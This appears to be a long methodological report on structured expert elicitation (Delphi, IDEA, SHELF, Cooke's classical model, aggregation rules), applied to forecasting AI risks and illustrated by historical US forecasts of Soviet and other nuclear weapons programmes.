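Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s to get the benefits of a meeting without its social pressures. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, and the organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread. Experts then answer again, and they repeat this until the answers stop changing much, usually after two or three rounds. In the classic version, the experts help to define the questions in an opening round, and those whose answers fall outside the middle half must explain why.

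Delphi surveys keep answers anonymous to reduce deference, and their repeated rounds let experts change their minds without losing face. They do less to prevent anchoring, since experts may anchor on the published median or stick to their own first answers.

Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate answers, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties. Only five of the 12 found a clear improvement, and the other seven gave partial support. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of the experiments used students, and some asked about facts such as the diameter of Jupiter.

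Two of the mixed results matter to anyone who wants to know when a capability will arrive. Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that Delphi rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. Brockhoff found in 1975 that Delphi did better than ordinary meetings on factual questions but worse on forecasts.

The kind of feedback seems to matter more than the number of rounds. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright, some people saw only the group's averages, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw neither. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. People shown the averages changed their forecasts more but didn't tend to become more accurate. Rowe and Wright recommend sending everyone both the average and the reasons.

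### What 272 AI experts were asked

Saeri and colleagues used Delphi to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They recruited people by email, through nominations from other participants, through a public self-nomination form, and through professional networks. Of the 826 people invited by email or nominated by other participants, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The researchers could not track the response rate for the other two routes. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Nine participants said they worked for frontier AI companies.

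Participants rated severity only for risks they claimed expertise in. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for "weapons and cyberattacks". Biology was not an area of expertise they could choose, so it is unclear how many of the 84 knew any biology.

In the first round, in September 2025, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. In October and November they could revise their answers after seeing charts of the panel's ratings, other participants' comments and summaries of those comments. The forms came with their earlier answers filled in, which saved time but also made it easiest to keep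 the first answer. 214 people completed all three rounds.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030, assuming no new safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic safeguards, both averages fell to about 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

These numbers depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state, or an infrastructure collapse that left several countries without power. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers more than mass death, since a costly enough wave of cybercrime would count. The losses might not have to come from a single disaster. An expert who added them up over the five years would reach $100 billion at $20 billion a year,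 and at least one participant did reason in yearly totals. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of these harms already cost more than that each year.

Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures to those definitions, so the two sets of forecasts may not conflict. But a client who quoted one figure without its definition could make the danger seem at least sixty times larger or smaller.

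The study also left unclear how much of the harm AI had to cause. One participant asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the uplift, meaning the extra harm compared with a world without AI. When a co-author announced the results in Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would barely change, the reader suggested, AI might just have become associated with dangers that already existed.

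The averages hide much disagreement. If a fifth of a panel put catastrophe at 80% and everyone else put it at 5%, the mean would be 20%, which nobody gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The ranking of risks is also fragile, because the five most severe scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale and the groups of people who rated them only partly overlapped.

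Adding up the 18 probabilities would not give an overall risk, because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The weapons category also includes national programmes for autonomous weapons, so it gives no separate figure for biology. It also gives no date for any capability. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The numbers are more useful as evidence that people who work on AI risk are worried about many things at once.

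### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It keeps Delphi's private answers but adds a discussion, mainly so that experts can check whether they understood the question the same way.

First, experts investigate the question and answer it privately. They give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. Asking in this order is meant to reduce anchoring, and stating a confidence level has been shown to reduce overconfidence. The organiser then rescales every range to the same confidence level to make them comparable. Suppose an expert estimates that something will take six years and is 40% confident that it will take between four and eleven. To convert this into an 80% range, the organiser doubles the distance on each side of the best estimate, giving two to sixteen years. The conversion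 is rough, and the expert can correct it in the next round.

Next, a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and asks people with high and low estimates to explain them. The experts don't have to agree. They each make a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the results. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used this approach to rank emerging issues in biology, keeping scores anonymous in both rounds and using discussion to clarify terms rather than reach consensus.

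In the reef study, the discussion helped participants find mistakes and improve their estimates. One participant had entered 60 for the density of starfish after confusing it with the percentage of coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6. Another had misunderstood where the reef was. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The share of group ranges that contained the true value rose from 69% to 77%, close to the target of 80%.

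That rise amounts to one more correct range out of 13. Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from asking people to think again. The forecasts also reached only months ahead, on subjects with years of monitoring data, which makes them much easier than predicting when a new AI capability will arrive. Hemming and colleagues did see little sign of conformity. The typical participant changed only three of their best estimates, so stubbornness looked like a bigger problem than conformity.

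### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings experts together to agree on a single probability distribution. After training and a practice question, the experts describe their evidence and declare any interests. Each expert privately gives a minimum and maximum, then a median, then the quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts. This order is meant to limit anchoring and overconfidence. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers, shows the curves to the group and leads a discussion of the differences.

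Complete agreement is often unrealistic, so the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets experts agree on an answer without giving up their own opinions, and should reduce the influence of personal stakes and rivalries. Once the group has a probability curve, the facilitator states what it implies, such as a one-in-ten chance that the capability arrives within three years, and the experts can revise it.

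Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tested SHELF with three neurology experts who were helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test. The experts answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then as a group using SHELF. The group did better than a simple average of the individual answers on all three scoring rules, and better than a mathematical weighting method on two of them. As in the reef study, discussion exposed misunderstandings. One expert's answers had differed most from the others' on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people rather than percentages, and they moved closer during the meeting.

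The evidence is weak because the test involved only three experts and ten questions. The group had also seen the individual answers before giving its own, so it had a chance to reconsider them, while the simple average used them unchanged. Two of the three experts had helped write the trial's grant application, so the test provides little evidence of how well SHELF works when experts have opposing interests.

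SHELF also depends heavily on its facilitator, who has to notice when a senior expert is dominating the meeting. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measures how much facilitators affect group dynamics in these exercises, and of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA and SHELF properly. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* finds a lack of evidence for almost every choice of elicitation method.

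### Learning or conformity

Experts' answers usually move closer together when they see each other's, either because they have learned something or because they have become less willing to stand out. Rowe and Wright's experiment shows that both can happen, since seeing other people's reasons tended to move participants towards the truth, but seeing only the averages did not. Agreement in the final round is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the organiser also reports why people changed their answers. Agreement may also appear without anyone changing their mind, if the dissenters drop out.

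The width of the ranges is hard to interpret for the same reason. Williams and colleagues' SHELF group gave narrower ranges than the mathematical methods did, which they say could reflect either knowledge gained in discussion or overconfidence. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports the opposite effect in a study of New Zealand bays. A calibration check could show whether narrower ranges are justified, but Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 would require 1,546 judgements.

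Morgan generally prefers not to combine experts' forecasts. If half a panel thinks beginners mainly lack information and expects AI uplift in three years, while the other half thinks they lack manual skill and expects it in twenty, an average of about twelve years represents nobody's view. It also hides the disagreement that research might settle. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, preferred the single-peaked curves that the SHELF group agreed on. When they averaged their experts' curves instead, some of the averages had two peaks, which they thought implausible as any one person's belief. They accept, though, that two peaks could be useful to a client whose experts can't agree.

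A client setting a budget may still need one number, but also needs to know whether it came from experts who agreed or from two camps that didn't. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. More evidence could settle a dispute about facts, but more rounds of questions would not settle one about values. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to stop once answers are stable, even if they still differ, because further rounds might only force a consensus.

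## Combining the experts' answers

Aggregation means combining several people's forecasts into one. Common ways of doing this can produce very different forecasts from the same answers. Suppose three experts put the chance that a capability will exist by 2030 at 2%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 24%, while the median, or middle answer, is 10%.

Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, 10% is 1 to 9, and 60% is 3 to 2. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives about 1 to 6.6, or a probability of 13%. A client who would pay for safeguards at a probability of 20% or higher would buy them if they used the mean of the probabilities, but not if they used the median or the averaged odds.

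The rules also react differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| The three answers | Mean | Median | Averaged odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2%, 10%, 99% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

The median stays at 10% throughout. Using it protects the forecast from a typing error or an expert with wild views, but it also discards a warning from the one expert who has seen something the others haven't. Averaged odds depend heavily on answers close to 0% or 100%, and a single answer of exactly 0% would make the result zero regardless of the other answers. This sensitivity is a serious drawback for unprecedented events, because few experts have any basis for choosing between 2% and 0.01%.

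All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which is sometimes not extreme enough. Suppose three experts all started from 5%, found different evidence, and each moved to 10%. Together, their evidence justifies more than 10%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the right method is to add up the experts' shifts in log-odds, which here gives 33%. If all three had read the same report, the answer would be 10%. Experts' evidence usually overlaps a good deal, and the same work cites a 2014 finding that doubling the average shift performs well on real data. In this example, doubling would give 19%.

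These corrections require a starting probability. If the experts had started from 20% and come down to 10%, adding up their shifts would give 2% instead of 33%. For a capability that has never existed, there may be no agreed starting probability.

### Combining ranges

Experts who forecast dates usually give ranges, and many analysts average the ends of the ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi call this a common and rather severe mistake in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. It is as narrow as either original, and both experts think the answer probably lies outside it. A better method is to average the experts' probabilities for each possible answer, then read the median and range off the combined curve. Here the combined range would stretch from about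 0 to 11, reflecting the experts' disagreement.

The method of combining answers matters even if the client wants only a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The mean of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined curves was close to 200.

Across 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their curves with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as weighting the curves by each expert's past performance. Cooke and colleagues describe these differences as error reductions of 46% and 65%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of about 32% and 39%.

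*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports much larger differences between methods for the same panels. The average error was 1,472 times the true value when analysts averaged the experts' medians, 3.8 times when they weighted the experts' curves equally, and 2.2 times when they weighted them by performance. A few enormous misses can dominate such averages, so the ratios of 1.46 and 1.65 are a better guide to the usual gain. Neither study tests the median of the experts' medians, which many surveys report and which extreme answers would affect less.

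### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, the best-known method for giving some experts more weight than others. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes it in full.

Before or alongside the real questions, the experts answer seed questions. These are questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, and the experts do not. For each one, an expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time. The expected shares are therefore

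p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how often the true answers fell in each interval, writes the observed shares as s, and calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the four intervals. An empty interval adds nothing. T is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

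Even an accurate expert can do badly by chance, so the analyst needs to know how large a T chance could produce. If the expert's probabilities are accurate and the seed questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to one, so only three can vary freely. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, of a T at least as large as the one observed. Statisticians call this a p-value.

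Here are two experts who have each answered ten seed questions:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

Expert A's shares are (0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.0527 − 0.0471 + 0.0693 = 0.0749. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives T = 1.50. An accurate expert would get a T at least this large 68% of the time, so there is no sign that Expert A's probabilities are wrong.

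Expert B's shares are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and the sum is 0.5375 − 0.1216 − 0.1622 + 0.2773 = 0.5310, so T is 10.62. Half of the true answers fell outside Expert B's 90% ranges, when only one in ten should have. An accurate expert would score this badly or worse only 1.4% of the time.

The score doesn't give the probability that an expert is accurate. It also ignores how far the true answer fell outside a range, so missing a date by a month counts the same as missing it by fifty years. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, would score 0.55, less than Expert A, because ranges that never miss may be too wide.

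An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that interval. The expert's percentiles divide the interval into four parts, and the score for the question is the sum of p ln(p/r) over those parts, where p is the probability the expert gives to a part and r is that part's share of the interval's length. The analyst then averages these scores over the questions.

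Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100 years. An expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 50 and 95 years has spread the probability evenly and scores zero. An expert who gives 10, 20 and 40 years for the same percentiles scores 0.88. The true answer affects this score only by setting the interval, so an expert can raise the score just by giving narrower ranges.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If Expert A has an information score of 1 and Expert B has 2, their weights are 0.68 and 0.028, so Expert A gets 96% of the total. Cooke intends calibration to dominate the weights. Calibration scores can differ between experts by factors of thousands. Information scores vary much less, and mainly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

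Finally, experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty, because with it experts can maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory requires a cut-off but does not give its value, so the analyst tries different values and keeps the one whose combined forecast has the highest product of calibration and information scores on the seed questions. Cooke stresses that giving experts no weight does not mean rejecting them, because the remaining experts may already capture what they know.

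In Cooke's Classical Model, the combined forecast often depends on one or two experts. About three-quarters of the 530 experts whom Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) reanalysed a panel on political violence in which all 15 experts who had answered every seed question scored below 0.001. The model still gave one of them 98.2% of the weight. A client who sees only the final forecast would not know that the expert with the most weight had scored badly, so the client's report should include the calibration scores as well as the weights.

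### Testing the weights on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 panels. Performance weights did better on the seed questions in 32 panels, but this is weak evidence because the answers to those same questions had been used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that earlier comparisons of this kind also judged the methods by calibration times information, the formula Cooke uses to set the weights.

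Robert Clemen of Duke University had raised the problem years before in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), which asked how the method performed on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce at least nine wins about one time in five. Clemen compared equal weights to index funds, which stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

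In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80%, the other at 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes a tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted forecast does badly whichever toss is removed.

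The bias is real, but the example is extreme because the two experts are exactly tied. If the coin had landed heads eight times, removing one toss would hardly have changed the weights.

Cooke instead split each of 13 panels' seed questions in half, and used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The probability of at least 20 such results by luck is low, at 0.0047. Cooke gave 0.0012, which is the probability of at least 21. The two comparisons from each panel involve the same experts, however, so they are not fully independent.

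Later tests split the questions in many more ways. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in *The effect of the number of seed variables* (2014). Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and test them on the rest, because weights based on only a few questions are unstable. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing them. Cooke and colleagues later extended the same test to 49 panels.

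| Test | Panels | Questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, 2008 reply | 13 | Each half in turn | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | About 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | About 20% | 42 of 49 |

Many panels appear in more than one row, so the wins can't be added across rows. The results also vary a lot between panels. On held-back questions, performance weights scored about twice as high as equal weights for a panel on biological agents, but less than half as high for a panel on surgery. Colson and Cooke suggest a client might choose equal weights when performance weights do worse on held-back questions.

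Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and collaborators. Lin and Cheng, who worked separately, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels but no significant difference when they expanded the test to 40. Colson and Cooke question those results because the software Lin and Cheng used gave different numbers from Cooke's. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) faults Bolger and Rowe's critical evaluation of the model for not using the public data on experts' performance.

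### What performance weights improve

On held-back questions, performance weights score better overall than equal weights because they produce narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that information scores were about twice as high with performance weights, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

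*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* tried five measures of calibration, and weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally on four of them. The exception was a standard score that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities, and the paper criticises it for overlooking important biases.

Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. Cooke's reply shows why people disagree about which score to use. In his example, two forecasters each predict rain on 1,000 days, giving a 5% chance on a hundred days, 15% on another hundred, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Lower Brier scores are better, yet the perfectly calibrated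 forecaster scores 0.17 and the badly calibrated one scores 0.08.

Cooke uses this example to show that rewarding individual forecasts is a different goal from finding accurate probabilities. The badly calibrated forecaster scores higher on discrimination, but a client who needs a trustworthy range of dates has more reason to use Cooke's score.

Outside Cooke's panels, equal weights have a strong record. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which combines economists' inflation forecasts, calls equal weights difficult to outperform. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) notes that researchers call this difficulty the "forecast combination puzzle", and that treating forecasters as equally good is a plausible default when nobody is sure who is better. Equal weights also need no seed questions. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert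 Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's model to the Great Barrier Reef forecasts and found that it could improve them but was not guaranteed to.

Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off may be part of the problem. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With Cooke's optimised cut-off, which left almost all the weight on one or two experts, performance weights did little or no better than equal weights. But Calleo's experts were simulated, and in Colson and Cooke's real panels the cut-off improved scores on the seed questions themselves.

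### Can seed questions test forecasts of something new?

Performance weights are useful only if the experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real ones. Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts differ by more than luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, which removed any lasting differences in skill, and compared the real panels with the shuffled ones. With luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have been above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 panels, but this happened in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

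This shows that skill carries over from one seed question to another. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the questions of interest if the differences in performance come from something particular to the seed questions. Researchers can rarely check this because they seldom learn the true answers to the questions of interest.

Hemming and colleagues say that good seed questions require the same knowledge as the real questions, take the same form, and ideally ask for predictions rather than past facts. It is hard to meet all these conditions at once for a capability that has never existed.

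An organiser could ask virologists about unpublished laboratory results, such as how many beginners completed a task. These questions would test relevant knowledge, but only of the present, and Rowe and Wright found that expertise helps less in predicting change. The organiser could instead ask for short-range forecasts, such as the next AI model's score on a virology test, but an expert who predicts well over a few months may have no special skill at predicting ten years ahead.

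The dates of past inventions seem closer to the real question, but experts may already know the famous ones. They are less likely to know the dates of obscure inventions, but only technologies that arrived have an arrival date. These questions would therefore favour experts who habitually expect technologies to arrive, and would never test whether experts can recognise one that won't. The classical model also requires experts to give a 95th percentile, which they can't do if they seriously doubt that the capability will ever arrive.

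Seed questions about AI would also be connected, because unexpectedly fast progress would make an expert wrong on many of them at once. The standard calibration score treats each error as a separate mistake. In Calleo's simulations, as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, instead of the intended 5%. Calleo also estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three real panels, one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil and economic growth, contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent questions. These estimates depend on how the analyst models the connections.

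The effect on the weights can be large. If the ten questions in the earlier example were worth only five independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction would halve T. Expert B's calibration score would rise from 0.014 to 0.15, and Expert A's from 0.68 to 0.86. Expert A's score would be about six times Expert B's, instead of 49 times. Correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts in the simulations, and sometimes made them slightly worse, but the corrected scores more fairly reflect how much evidence the seed questions provide about each expert.

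Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value and takes up the experts' time. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's view that the model probably needs more than ten seed questions. Even ten independent questions reveal little about how well an expert forecasts the early dates that matter most for safety. If an expert's 5th percentiles are accurate, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten answers will fall below them. If answers fall below them twice as often as the expert stated, that chance is still 35%.

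Seed questions can expose experts whose ranges are much too narrow, and a client has good reason to distrust those experts' ranges for a new capability too. But seed questions are unlikely to settle whether beginners mainly lack information or manual skill, because experts on either side could do equally well on them and get the same weight.

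## Nuclear weapons, missiles and other military technology

On 24 August 1949 the CIA circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. This is one of the best-documented cases of a dangerous capability arriving before experts expected it. Over the following decades, however, American forecasts about nuclear weapons and missiles more often gave dates that were too early.

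### The first Soviet bomb

American officials disagreed about how soon another country could build an atomic bomb even before the United States had tested one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised wartime science for the US government, advised in September 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up with the United States in three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the atomic bomb project, told officials in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need twenty years, partly because he thought it had little usable uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years after the first American test.

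The CIA's estimates fell between these two. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them through the agency's own documents:

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
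| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The most serious error was in the "earliest" column, where every date was too late. In its July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", which was about ten months after the actual test.

The analysts had misjudged the Soviet uranium supply. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and the analysts estimated Soviet reserves from geological surveys made before the war. They also had newer evidence suggesting a larger supply. Steury describes how an informant at a chemical works in East Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of purified calcium a month, when the United States produced three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to make uranium metal,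 and the analysts calculated that it could support up to 60 tons of metal a month. In June 1947 they wrote that the shipments suggested the Soviets were building two large reactors. They then set this aside because, by their own figures, the Soviets didn't have enough ore to run them.

The same June 1947 report gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit". The analysts assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942, and that in the worst case they would progress from there as fast as the Americans had. The American project took 31 months to get from that reactor to its first test, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950.

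American experience was a very good guide to the Soviet timetable, at least for the analysts' worst-case estimate, although Steury argues that it was a poor one. The Soviets started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts were right about the pace and wrong about the starting point by about six months. They later gave mid-1953 as a more confident date because they assumed that shortages would slow the Soviets down.

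British intelligence also based its forecast of January 1951 mainly on uranium. The two countries' estimates relied on the same mistaken premise, so their rough agreement was not independent confirmation. Until at least 1950, the CIA's analysts also believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project.

The Soviet test was an unusually clear event, but the United States still had to detect it. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the country had only an interim network for detecting nuclear tests, which began to operate routinely in the spring of 1949. If the Soviets had tested a year earlier, the Americans might not have been able to date the test promptly.

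### How many countries would build the bomb

At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. By the end of 1979, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel almost certainly had untested nuclear weapons.

Kennedy's warning is the most famous of many overestimates. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review for the Brookings Institution, compares sixty years of declassified US estimates and published expert forecasts with what happened. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states if arms control failed, including the four that already had the bomb. Yusuf describes this as a prediction of 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states. Kennedy's total is less extreme than that, but still at least twice the actual number.

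A month earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and, most historians believe, Israel got it in that time. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built a few bombs and dismantled them. The other four never built any.

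A simple trend line would have been more accurate than McNamara's forecast. Four countries had tested nuclear bombs in the eighteen years before he wrote, a rate of about two per decade. The near-perfect match with what followed is partly luck because the numbers are so small, but anyone could have made the calculation at the time.

Independent experts tended to be more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private research group, used measures of industry and technology to identify twelve countries that could make a few bombs within five years. Of the twelve, only France, China and India ever did. In 1966 the writer Leonard Beaton thought that 32 countries might have the bomb by 1995. Yusuf calls Beaton's estimate little more than conjecture, and finds that only the National Planning Association's study, of those he reviewed, stated the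 basis for its projections.

Surprises made the forecasts more pessimistic. In 1966 US intelligence named only India as able to develop nuclear weapons within several years. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to do so, including Taiwan, Argentina, Libya and Spain. Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build bombs. A single test by a country that analysts had watched for a decade was weak evidence that Spain would build a bomb, but it made nuclear tests easier to imagine.

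The lists included every country that eventually built the bomb, but this is weak evidence of good forecasting because a long enough list will rarely miss anyone. Yusuf calculates that if every country ever treated as a leading suspect had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009, instead of the actual nine.

The agencies did not do much better at predicting when particular countries would test:

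| Country | Year of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1957 | Test after 1967 | Tested in 1964 |
| China | 1960 | Test in 1962–64 | Tested in 1964 |
| China | 1963 | Test in 1963–64 | Tested in 1964 |
| India | 1963 | Test in 1967–68 | Tested in 1974 |
| India | 1966 | Test in 1967 | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 1960 | Could have a bomb by 1966–68 | Never built one |
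| Sweden | 1960 | Could have a bomb by 1967–68 | Never built one |

Yusuf tabulates only countries that went on to test, which leaves out the largest errors. The last two rows come from elsewhere in his review. He also counts the 1966 estimate for India as correct because India was the next country to test, although the estimated date was seven years too early.

In China's row for 1963, the forecast date was right but the reasoning was wrong, which a score based only on the date would not show. The analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought that China would not have enough enriched uranium for a uranium bomb until 1966 at the earliest. China's first bomb used enriched uranium.

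### Ability and decision

Most of these overestimates arose because forecasters worked out which countries could build a bomb and assumed that they would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. This was a reasonable summary of the short history of nuclear weapons, but Canada could probably have built a bomb by 1957 and never tried.

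The probability that a country has a bomb by a given date is the probability that it is able to build one by then, multiplied by the probability that, if able, it decides to and finishes in time. Suppose each of ten countries has a 90% chance of being able to build a bomb within a decade, and a 15% chance of doing so if it is able. We would expect about nine to have the ability, but only one or two to build a bomb. A forecaster who considers only ability will predict nine, even with perfect knowledge of what each country is able to build.

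Some forecasters did separate a country's ability to build a bomb from its political will to do so. In 1962, Beaton and the science journalist John Maddox published a table that gave ten countries' earliest dates for a bomb in one column and their political mood in another. They expected China to be able to build one between 1963 and 1965 and Israel between 1968 and 1971, and both estimates were close. They described the mood in eight of the ten countries as non-nuclear. Four years later, Beaton largely abandoned this caution and made his forecast of 32 nuclear states.

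In his memorandum, McNamara also rated the motivation of his eight countries. He rated China's "high", Israel's "moderate to high", West Germany's "moderate", and the rest "low" or "unclear". Of the eight, only China and Israel had the bomb within the decade. The ratings were far from perfect, since he also gave Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, "moderate to high". But they were much more informative than the list of eight. Kennedy left them out when he spoke to the press.

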